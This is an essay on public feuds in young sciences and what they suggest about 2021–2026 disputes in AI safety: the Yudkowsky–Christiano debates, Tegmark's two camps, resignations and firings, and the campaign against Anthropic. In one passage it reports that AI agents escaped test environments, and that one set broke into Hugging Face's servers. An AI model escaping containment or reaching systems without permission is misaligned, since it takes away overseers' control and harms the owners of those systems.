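# Public feuds in young sciences and what they say about splits in AI safety

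## What is a public feud in science, and what makes a science young?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, up to human extinction. Its technical part, alignment research, is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In 2025 and 2026, some of the field's leading members began to denounce one another in public. For example, in *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo accused named colleagues of helping the big AI companies race ahead in the name of safety. Open disagreement may be how science should work, since it lets others judge the arguments, but it may also split a field into camps that no longer learn from each other.

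Researchers in other sciences have feuded in public, and some of those feuds are over, so we can study how they ended. We need to be careful about the words we use and about how much a past feud can prove about a present one.

### From disagreement to schism

A scientific controversy is a sustained disagreement among researchers over a claim, a method or the direction of a field. It becomes a public feud when the parties argue in front of outsiders, such as journalists, funders or legislators, and also question each other's competence, motives or conduct. Both conditions are required, so a polite televised debate between physicists with rival theories is not a public feud, and neither is private hostility between colleagues.

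A camp is one side of a dispute, whether or not its members share a method or an institution. A school is a group of researchers who share assumptions and methods and train students in them. A schism is a split after which the parties no longer share venues, collaborators or standards of evidence.

An invented case shows how a single disagreement can pass through all of these. Ana Ruiz publishes a test which, she reports, catches language models when they hide their aims. Tom Beck runs it on other models and finds that it flags the harmless ones just as often. The disagreement becomes a controversy as they trade papers for two years and other researchers join in. It becomes a public feud when Beck tells a newspaper that Ruiz's employer needed a good result before a product launch, and Ruiz replies on her blog that Beck cannot do statistics. People who have never run the test begin to take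 sides, forming camps whose members may have little else in common. A lawyer who wants stricter rules quotes Beck, and an investor quotes Ruiz. Meanwhile, Ruiz's doctoral students learn to build better tests of the same kind, while Beck's learn to take models apart and study the mechanism inside. These two groups are now schools, and each thinks the other has started in the wrong place. If, some years later, they go to different workshops, never write together, and would not accept each other's results as evidence, the field has had a schism.

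Disputes don't have to follow this order. A feud can die down the week after the newspaper story, and schools can exist for decades before their members insult each other. The amount of public argument is also a poor measure of how far a dispute has gone, because people who have stopped reading each other's work may have little left to argue about.

Sociologists of science distinguish scientific controversy from private quarrels, commercial rivalries and political debates. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would settle the matter. Suppose Beck and Ruiz are arguing about a test. If Beck is aggrieved because Ruiz once left his name off a paper, the quarrel is private, and an apology might settle it. If their employers sell competing tests, the rivalry is commercial, and customers will decide. If they agree on what the test measures but differ over whether the law should require it,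 the debate is political, and more measurements will not end it. Only a disagreement about whether the test works is a scientific controversy, which calls for further research. Real disputes mix all of these, and those in alignment research are especially likely to, since many of the researchers work for companies that compete to build the systems in question. It therefore makes sense to ask what would settle each charge in a feud, rather than the feud as a whole.

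### Fields without a paradigm

In this report, a young science is a field whose practitioners do not yet agree on its basic problems, methods and standards of success, however long ago it was founded. The idea owes most to Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, used "paradigm" for an achievement, such as Newton's work on light, that later researchers take as their model of which problems to work on and how to solve them. He argued that before a field has such a model, it looks quite different from textbook science.

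His main example is the study of light, which by this measure stayed young for about two thousand years, from antiquity to the end of the seventeenth century. In all that time there was no generally accepted view of what light is. Some writers thought it was particles that leave a body, others thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and others thought that something also travels out from the eye. Each school emphasized the observations that its own theory explained best, and made special adjustments for the rest or left them for later. Because writers had no common body of belief to take for granted, each had to start the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to discuss. Much of what they wrote was therefore aimed at rival schools. Kuhn insisted that these people were scientists and that Newton drew on their findings, but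 he thought that their combined efforts amounted to something less than science.

Research on electricity followed the same pattern over a shorter period. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group regarded attraction as fundamental and explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical bounce. Another treated attraction and repulsion as equally fundamental. Neither had much success explaining conduction, the passage of electricity through a material. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid, but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. If electricity is a fluid, it should be possible to bottle it, and in the 1740s several members of this group tried. Their attempts led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge, which Kuhn doubted that anyone exploring at random would have found.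 Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, and this did more than any other argument to win over the next generation, even though his theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Some members of the older schools converted, and the profession ignored those who would not. Franklin reported that the abbé Nollet, once the most influential electrical researcher on the Continent, lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

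On this account, open quarrelling over fundamentals is normal in a young science and doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* presents the argument, it makes progress hard even within a single school, because the school's members spend so much effort disputing basics with the other schools.

Kuhn changed his mind on one point in a 1969 postscript, where he wrote that the early schools also have paradigms, each its own. When a field matures, it gains a particular kind of paradigm, one that supplies puzzles a clever researcher can expect to solve.

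Alignment researchers often call their field "pre-paradigmatic". In the short explanation *Pre-paradigmatic*, Dovetail, a group that works on agent foundations (the attempt to say precisely what an agent or a goal is), gives the usual reason, which is that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. Some add that readers often need to know who wrote a piece of alignment research to understand it, because authors leave the assumptions of their school unstated. Researchers also disagree about whose work is good and which results count as progress. And no one has yet aligned a system far more capable than people, so the field lacks an undisputed success like Franklin's with the Leyden jar.

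The label fits only in part. Dovetail also reports that the field generally agrees on a cluster of problems for which it is seeking a paradigm, which is more than the early writers on light had. Kuhn exempted fields such as biochemistry, which formed from mature specialties and so never went through the stage of warring schools. Alignment research borrows many of its tools from machine learning, and parts of it may be closer to biochemistry than to early optics. Some researchers reject the frame altogether, arguing that alignment is engineering and not a science that has yet to find its paradigm. The prefix "pre-" also implies that agreement will come in time. Kuhn offers no support for that prediction. He called the road to a firm consensus "extraordinarily arduous" and left open which parts of social science had reached one at all.

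### Arguing from past feuds

Anyone who predicts that alignment research will develop as some earlier science did is arguing from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of such arguments. A source case resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or something like it. Good and bad arguments share this form. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that they turn on an axis and that several have moons. He concluded that it was not unreasonable to suppose they had inhabitants.

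Adding more resemblances to Reid's list would not help much, because the list gives no reason to think that moons and rotation have anything to do with life. The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this into a rule in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected to the outcome in the source case, and the target must not be known to lack the features that caused it. Suppose that a feud in an older science ended when a new instrument let both sides see the thing they had been arguing about. That science and alignment research may both have had rich patrons and hostile pamphleteers, but these resemblances have no bearing on how the feud ended. The comparison is informative only if alignment researchers could get an instrument that does the same job.

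Hesse's rule may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to Franklin again, who predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning, since lightning and laboratory electricity shared a dozen other properties, such as the colour of their light and the crack they made. He was right, even though he had no causal account. But his prediction could be tested, and he ended his argument with "Let the experiment be made". We can't rerun a field's history to test an argument from past feuds, so that argument has to rely more on causes than Franklin's did.

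The hard part of using a historical case is finding what caused its outcome. *Negotiating History* (Bolinska and Martin, 2019) calls a case canonical for a given purpose when the features relevant to that purpose give a reasonably complete causal account of how the case turned out. One of its two examples is the eclipse of 1919. In the familiar version, Arthur Eddington measured the bending of starlight near the sun, and the result favoured Einstein's theory of gravity over Newton's. In 1980 John Earman and Clark Glymour reanalysed the published results and concluded that Eddington and his collaborator Frank Dyson had thrown out a good part of the data and ignored discrepancies in the rest. Others have speculated that Eddington, a pacifist, wanted to repair relations with German science after the war. If politics explains much of the outcome, the eclipse is weak evidence that decisive experiments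 settle disputes. We can test each feature's influence by asking whether the case would have turned out differently without it.

Historians do not always agree on what caused a feud. Steven Shapin explained the fight over phrenology in nineteenth-century Edinburgh by the social position of the people on each side, and Geoffrey Cantor objected that Shapin had not shown how social position affects anyone's beliefs. Bolinska and Martin do not think such disputes are hopeless, because historians can argue for one account over another and produce evidence about the case. That seems right, but it also means that someone may later overturn any explanation of an old feud.

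What we can learn from past feuds also depends on which ones people remember. Pitt's *The Dilemma of Case Studies* (2001) describes the general problem. An author who picks a case because it illustrates a point may have bent the history to fit, while an author who starts from the case can't reasonably generalise from one, or even from two or three. Burian's *The Dilemma of Case Studies Resolved* defends the method with studies of how researchers from different disciplines corrected biases that each discipline had on its own. Cases used in that way can show how something happens, but not how often.

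The record of famous feuds is most misleading about how common feuds are, because most scientific disagreement is quiet and the disputes that get into history books are mostly the loud ones. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (Lamers, Boyack and colleagues, 2021) searched more than four million articles for sentences that cite other work and also contain words of dissent, such as "refute" or "no consensus". It found explicit disagreement in about 0.31 per cent of citing sentences, with the highest rate in the social sciences and humanities and the lowest in mathematics and computer science. The researchers did not consider their list of phrases complete, so the true rate is probably higher. But a later historian could also easily miss an objection too mild for their search to catch, and when a referee talks an author out of a claim before publication, the disagreement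 may leave no record.

Choosing cases by their outcome can change a study's conclusions. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and each time the conclusion changed. We therefore learn little from finding public insults in every field that split until we also look at fields where people insulted each other and then made up. Kuhn's examples have the opposite bias. Optics, electricity and chemistry all eventually reached agreement, which is why they are known as sciences, so they cannot show how many quarrelling young fields never did.

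People usually compare splits in AI safety to the feuds over string theory, the attempt to describe all particles and forces as vibrations of tiny strings, and macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. Both feuds took place inside established disciplines. The string theorists and their critics had learned the same physics, and the macroeconomists had university departments and journals that would outlast any argument. Alignment researchers have much less shared training and fewer durable institutions, and these might determine how a feud ends, so the comparison also has to include younger sciences. Two of these are geology and the study of heredity, which Kuhn listed among the fields that went through a stage of fundamental disagreement. More recent examples are nanotechnology and the science of consciousness.

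## What are AI safety researchers fighting about in public?

Some public disputes in AI safety are about facts, such as how likely advanced AI is to escape human control. Others are about strategy, especially whether people who fear the technology should help build it. Still others are about conduct, with someone accusing a colleague or a company of carelessness or bad faith. The best-known dispute of 2021 was almost entirely about facts. By the autumn of 2026, the loudest disputes were about strategy and conduct, and they divided people who described the danger in much the same terms.

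### The dialogues of 2021

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organisations concerned with superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. In late 2021 it began publishing long written discussions between its staff and researchers who disagreed with them. Richard Ngo, who later wrote *What just happened?*, argued with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky about how hard alignment would be. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, argued with Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would become powerful.

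Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly. He reasoned that before anyone builds a machine that can transform the economy in a year, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms it more slowly. He had already predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected something more like a jump. He argued that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have been to the moon, so a modest change in design might bring an enormous gain in ability. He also thought that regulation could keep AI from changing the economy much until AI was already dangerous.

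If Christiano is right, alignment researchers will probably see weaker systems misbehave and can learn from them while mistakes can still be corrected. If Yudkowsky is right, a method that worked on every earlier system may fail on the first one that can resist correction, and researchers won't be able to try again.

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding something to bet on, because theories that differ wildly about a distant event can agree about the next few years. They did record different forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Christiano gave about an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this outcome about twice the probability, it favours his view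 by roughly two to one, which is weak evidence for a theory about the arrival of superintelligence. Some critics go further and say that no observation could refute arguments like his.

The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano was a scientific controversy but hardly a public feud. They argued in front of an audience, sometimes impatiently, but about how AI would develop, not about whether either of them was honest.

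### Safety against ethics

The quarrel of 2023 was less friendly. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. According to Fortune (2023), more than 1,000 experts signed, including Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning research. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs, but also about machines that might one day outsmart and replace people.

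Researchers in AI ethics, which studies fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI, attacked the letter within days. The letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper about large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote it, objected that the signers were worrying about imaginary minds while companies exploited workers, took people's data and spread synthetic media widely. They also thought talk of all-powerful AI made the products sound more capable than they were and drew attention away from the people responsible for them. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose what they had built and what they had trained it on.

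The two sides disagreed partly about facts, specifically whether such systems could ever become dangerous on their own, and partly about priorities. Bengio told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety is a false one. Lovely presents him as proof, since he spent years on the immediate harms of AI and also fears that it could end humanity. His example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a researcher can't hold both concerns, but a weaker answer to the worry that the two compete for attention, because a legislature may pass only one AI law in a session and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

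The quarrel continued in 2026. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said that since its first safety policy, Anthropic had focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from existing technology. Criminals had already used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and, according to cybersecurity researchers, to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf also criticized the company's conduct, accusing it of using a "veneer of safety" as marketing. Other researchers have measured how rarely people in safety and ethics write papers together.

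### Tegmark's two camps

The two sides in the dispute over strategy got names in 2025. That October the Future of Life Institute published another statement, whose signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs the institute, then wrote in a post that the AI safety community had increasingly split in two.

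Tegmark's Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members typically think somebody will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it had better be their own company or country. Camp B thinks nobody should race, because the result might be uncontrollable, might take power away from people or might kill everyone. On policy, Tegmark associated Camp A with voluntary commitments and Camp B with binding standards like those for medicines, which manufacturers have to show are safe before selling them.

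Tegmark's main evidence was a comparison of who signed two statements. In 2023, members of both camps, including the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tegmark offered the 2025 statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none of them signed. He admitted that a person's employer does not determine which camp they belong to. Someone at one of the top companies had told him he would have signed if he hadn't feared the professional consequences.

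Several readers replied that the existence of two strategies does not mean there are two groups. One complained that Tegmark did not understand their position, which was that people should try hard for global coordination, also invest in safety in case that fails, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop on its own. This reader thinks every developer should stop if they could all be made to, but that one careful developer should not stop while the others carry on. The position is coherent and perhaps common, but it belongs to neither camp, because Camp A treats a general halt as impossible and Camp B doesn't want the careful developer in the race.

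Refusing to sign the statement is also weak evidence that someone belongs to Camp A. One OpenAI employee declined because there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and because a ban might push development into secrecy. They encouraged colleagues to sign if they wanted to and did not believe signing would hurt their careers, which contradicts what Tegmark had heard from the frightened employee. Another reader liked the condition about scientific agreement but not the one about public support, because many good policies have been unpopular.

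Other critics thought the post might help create the division it described. They accepted that the disagreement over strategy was real and important, but argued that people who are asked which side they are on may start defending a side instead of examining their beliefs. Tegmark's defenders answered that a show of unity had been hiding a conflict between people whose plans would have very different results, and that "nuanced view" is too polite a term for a plan you think will kill everyone. One critic allowed that it is sometimes right to encourage factions, provided whoever does it admits that this makes it harder for everyone else to think together.

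### September to November 2026

The disputes of autumn 2026 followed several accidents that summer. In July, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta had also escaped from their test environments and reached the internet without permission.

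On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as responsible (Fortune, 2026). The post had over 115 million views by the next day. He told the reporter for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation.

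According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it is under, but he did not call it fake. Many retellings made his charge broader. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, conceded a good deal in his public reply. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He thought the company was making a real effort, but he didn't see clear signs that its alignment work would succeed. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reported that he also rated today's models as low risk. In the days after Coxon's resignation, the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown.

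On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the researchers published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and OpenAI defended itself on X the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both accounts.

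OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no further details.

The researchers denied mishandling anything. Korbak said he had heard he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI itself had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All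 three feared that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

On 8 October, the same day the researchers' letter appeared, Bengio (2026) called on people who truly put safety first to leave the companies. Writing in the newsletter Transformer, he addressed "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work" and described how he had once played down warnings about AI because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He argued that the companies' safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the main goal of getting the next model out. He also rejected the argument that one company or country has to win because the others would be worse, since in his view none of them is prepared to build AI safely.

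Bengio softened this by saying that he was not judging those who stay, and by granting that they have information and resources that outsiders lack. He was also recruiting. He had founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and the governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He wrote that LawZero and groups like it lacked time and "people like you". A reader at one of the companies could reasonably have taken his recruiting into account, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

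Seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 in an earlier split of the same kind, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. For most of its history, the company counted safety researchers among its closest allies. On 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading, some of those allies turned against it in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They wrote that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also said it used its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that served its own interests.

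The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, was behind the campaign. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), described the Center as joining a coalition, but its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), said the Center had led the statement. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed it.

As a group, the signers do not much resemble either of Tegmark's camps. They include Tegmark himself, MIRI president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who became famous for arguing that AI progress should go faster. Rumman Chowdhury, a prominent figure in AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who campaigns against the ideas behind much of AI safety, also signed. These people disagree about whether superintelligence is a danger and whether anyone should slow down. They still agreed about one company's conduct, which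 suggests that a long list of names against Anthropic is weak evidence of how many people share any particular view of AI risk.

On 19 November Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reported around a hundred protesters outside the company's San Francisco offices. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without people. Coxon spoke to the crowd. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported four arrests there. There was also a protest in New York.

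In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company wants to start a "race to the top" on safety by showing that a careful developer can succeed commercially, which would give rivals a reason to compete on safety too. The spokesperson said the company remains true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

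### Facts, strategy and conduct

The two sides of 2026 agreed more about the facts than their language suggests. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic despite his high estimate of the risk. Bengio wrote that when he briefed the UN Security Council on the recent accidents, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic gave speeches very similar to his own. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Researchers still disagree about how soon the danger will come, how hard alignment is and whether present systems give cause for alarm, and many in AI ethics reject this whole account of the danger. More research could narrow these differences.

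The main strategic question is whether a cautious company at the front of the race makes everyone safer. The answer depends partly on facts that are hard to establish, such as what the other companies would do if the cautious one stopped, and partly on values. Two people can agree that a project has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster, and that the chance would be two in ten if a less careful rival ran it, but still disagree about whether anyone is entitled to go ahead.

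Some of the charges about conduct would be fairly easy to check. Comparing the three researchers' messages with OpenAI's policy on sensitive information should show whether they broke it, though not whether the company would have overlooked the same messages from someone less troublesome. It is also on record that Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. The signers of the November statement take this as evidence of hypocrisy. But a company would make the same change if its leaders sincerely believed that falling behind would be worse for the world, so we can't tell from the change alone which explanation is right.

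In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argued for the more charitable explanation, that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but found it no more reassuring. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a team that built tools for its researchers, and left about three months before the letter appeared on 26 November. Zarkesh credited the leaders with useful alignment research, letting in outside evaluators and delaying the training of their next leading model, but accused Anthropic of speeding up the race and making cooperation harder. Anthropic justifies its place at the front by saying that it doesn't trust the others to lead, so its case for racing weakens as its opinion of its competitors improves. Its staff therefore have a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI, and Zarkesh admitted noticing the full extent of this bias only after leaving.

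On this account, people's beliefs about strategy distort how they judge others' conduct, and those judgements then make the strategy look right. Zarkesh's example was the negotiation over how to slow AI progress so that safety research can catch up. OpenAI had just published figures on how well its models predict text, which AI companies normally guard closely. Zarkesh saw this as an olive branch, because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh granted that OpenAI might also expect to do well under limits based on those figures, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do. Zarkesh wrote that almost any scheme will face reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic may find it difficult to separate its own objections from its interest in staying ahead.

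## What happens to a scientific dispute when it becomes public?

According to Shaya Zarkesh, Anthropic's staff had a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. Robert Merton, the American sociologist who did most to establish the sociology of science, saw something similar in his own field. In 1959 he told the World Congress of Sociology that rival groups of sociologists were mostly responding to caricatures of each other's work. His talk, which appeared in Spanish as *El conflicto social en torno a los estilos de la obra sociologica* (1961), describes the steps that led to this.

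### From attack to stereotype

Merton's sequence starts with an attack, such as some sociologists accusing others of studying trivia while war and poverty go unexamined. The accused strike back, and the groups grow further apart with each round. Because they are quarrelling in front of their colleagues, each side has a reputation to defend, and the exchange becomes "a status-battle more than a search for truth". Merton asked how many sociologists had ever publicly admitted a mistake because of such a quarrel. In the last step, each group mainly responds to a stereotype of what the other is saying.

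Merton's example was the rivalry between styles of sociology. Latin American sociologists tended to see North Americans as people who counted heads and dug up facts. Other sociologists had a reputation as incurable speculators, whose doctrines no evidence could refute. Merton allowed that the stereotypes had some basis, but he thought they became self-confirming. A sociologist who expects head-counting will notice it in a rival's paper and take it for the whole. He then sees little point in reading the rival's work properly, so he skims it for things to attack. He can't read everything in print anyway, so he is likely to skip the papers that might have changed his mind. Approaches that could coexist begin to look like opposites, and people insist that research must be either statistical or historical.

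Merton thought these quarrels were hard to stop because the parties are equals. A psychiatrist has a professional role and more authority than a patient, and so does not return the patient's insults, but scientists have no such difference in status and other equals are watching, so they answer contempt with contempt. Neutral colleagues can't easily help, because both sides call them eclectics, renegades or cowards. Readers were in roughly this position when they told Max Tegmark that they belonged to neither of his camps and his defenders replied that "nuanced view" was too polite a term.

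Merton did see some good in these quarrels. Many were really about how much attention each kind of work deserved. A dominant approach attracts the ablest newcomers, so its rivals produce less and become less attractive still. Loud and even unfair protests can keep a neglected line of research alive. He also borrowed a hypothesis from the earlier sociologists Georg Simmel and Edward Ross that a society split along a dozen lines running in different directions is less likely to break apart than one split along a single line. People who oppose each other on one question are then allies on another, as many signers of the November statement against Anthropic were.

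Merton had little evidence for the sequence. He drew on reports about sociology in twelve countries, nearly all of whose authors said they had found only fragments to work from, and he warned that his own paper was more speculative still. He did not trace any one quarrel from first attack to final stereotype, or count the quarrels that stopped halfway. He also took part in the dispute himself. He promised not to judge the merits of either side, but then spent several pages answering the charge of triviality, pointing out that some of Galileo's contemporaries had thought it a waste of time to roll balls down slopes. When he restated the sequence in 1968, the people whom critics dismissed as "mere nose-counters" were theorists of the middle range, whose programme was Merton's own. *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words*, a set of extracts, gives his definition of middle-range theories as limited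 sets of assumptions that yield testable hypotheses.

We should therefore treat the sequence as a hypothesis. Some of its steps are easy to check, such as whether rivals still read each other's recent papers and describe them in terms the authors would accept. Philosophers have since built formal models of how groups polarize.

### Other people's mistakes

Merton put much of the blame on the audience, but scientists also caricature their opponents in private. In *Accounting for error*, the sociologists Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) analysed interviews with biochemists who disagreed about how cells make ATP, a molecule that stores and carries energy in the cell. According to the chemiosmotic theory, protons build up on one side of a membrane and the cell makes ATP as they flow back. Gilbert and Mulkay gave everyone pseudonyms and called the theory's originator Spencer.

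Supporters and opponents of the theory each said that their own view came straight from the experiments, and blamed the other side's view on stubbornness, a forceful personality, a career built on the wrong theory or living in America. If all these accounts were true, every major contributor to the field would have been incompetent. One supporter thought that Gowan, a senior opponent, was too prejudiced to make the effort to understand the theory. Gowan thought that Spencer had spread it through little grey books that no referee had reviewed, and that his followers had given it "an aura of fact".

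The explanations also changed with the point a speaker was making. The chemist Wisbech had proposed a theory that partly resembled Spencer's. When he stressed the differences, he called Spencer "an extremely naive man" who did not understand the chemistry, but when he treated the central idea as shared, he said that Spencer's experiments had shown it to be basically correct and that others had resisted it because it threatened their status. Roberts, a biochemist, had not decided how many protons cross the membrane, so he was ready to say either that Spencer's critics had rushed their experiments or that Spencer's intuition had misled him, depending on who turned out to be right.

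Gilbert and Mulkay concluded that such accounts are useless as evidence of why anyone believed anything. That seems right about a charge of bias with nothing else to support it, since almost anyone who thinks a colleague is wrong can easily make one. It seems too sweeping when there is separate evidence of a motive, such as a contract or shares. The pattern extends to people who change their minds, because they have to explain their own earlier error. Zarkesh's charge of bias at Anthropic may well be true, but we would expect a person who had changed sides to make it whether or not it was true.

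The biochemists left their remarks about personality out of their research papers and wrote as though only the experiments mattered. In a public feud, people publish the personal remarks they used to make in private, and the targets feel they have to reply.

### Drawing the boundary of science

A harsher way to dismiss opponents is to say that their work is not science. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term "boundary work" for scientists' efforts to define science so that it includes their own work and excludes a competitor's. His first example is John Tyndall, a physicist who gave public lectures at the Royal Institution in Victorian London. Tyndall wanted money and university posts for scientists when both were scarce, and he had two competitors for the public's respect.

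One competitor was the Church, which at the government's request called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall encouraged an experiment in which the nation would pray for a single hospital and someone would compare its death rates before and after. Nobody ran it, but the proposal caused a furious debate. The other competitor was engineering, since many people believed that self-taught mechanics had built the railways and telegraphs without scientists' help. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the Church, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against the engineers.

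Both descriptions were accurate enough, and he used whichever one excluded his competitor. Gieryn inferred that science has no fixed boundary and that scientists redraw it to suit their interests. But a boundary that serves someone's interests may still be correct. Chemists gained from keeping alchemy out of the curriculum, and they were right about alchemy. String theorists and their critics have drawn the boundary of physics in different places, and showing what each side stood to gain does not tell us which side is right.

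### Weber's gravitational waves

The British sociologist Harry Collins claims that evidence can fail to settle a dispute even when everyone accepts that the other side is doing science. He based this largely on the case of Joseph Weber, an American physicist who reported detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Weber's detectors were heavy metal bars that should ring very faintly as a wave passes through. Collins interviewed scientists about this and three other topics in 1972, as a doctoral student (*Gravity's Ghost*, 2011). The field was tiny, and he counts eight interviews on gravitational waves that year and 14 more later (*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, 2016).

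Collins used the term "core set" for the few scientists whose own experiments or calculations bear directly on a controversy. Everyone else, including most other physicists, hears about the work second-hand, often without the doubts that the core set still has. So once a dispute is public, most people arguing about it are outside the core set, and they may be more certain than the people inside it.

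Other groups built bars and found nothing. Either there were no waves as strong as Weber's, or these groups had built poor detectors. A good detector registers waves when they are there, so to pick out the good detectors you would need to know whether the waves are there, and to know that you would need a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress. Godin and Gingras (2002), in *The experimenters' regress*, summarize his conclusion: facts alone cannot close a controversy, because scientists cannot judge the apparatus independently of the result. The circle does not arise with every instrument. Collins also studied scientists trying to copy a laser, and none of them had any doubt about whether a laser was working.

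In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins argued that the dispute ended because of how physicists wrote about Weber's claim, rather than because of their results. A physicist who found no gravitational waves could conclude either that there were none or that he lacked the skill to detect them. Then Richard Garwin flatly denied Weber's claim in print, and others began to write in the same way. By about 1975 hardly anyone believed Weber, though he would maintain his claim until he died in 2000.

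Other writers think the physicists had better reasons than this. According to an article in Nautilus, the critics' results were far more credible than Weber's. One objection was that Weber had found signals at apparently the same moment in two sets of data that were really recorded four hours apart. No passing wave could have caused those matches, so his method was probably finding patterns in noise. Physicists could also test a bar by giving it a small electrical jolt of known strength. Weber's analysis picked up the jolts less well than his critics' did, and he replied that a real wave might not look like a jolt. Franklin argues in *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational wave experiments were not typical, because in most experiments physicists can tell whether a test signal is a good substitute for the real one. If he is right, the regress is a real problem that rarely arises.

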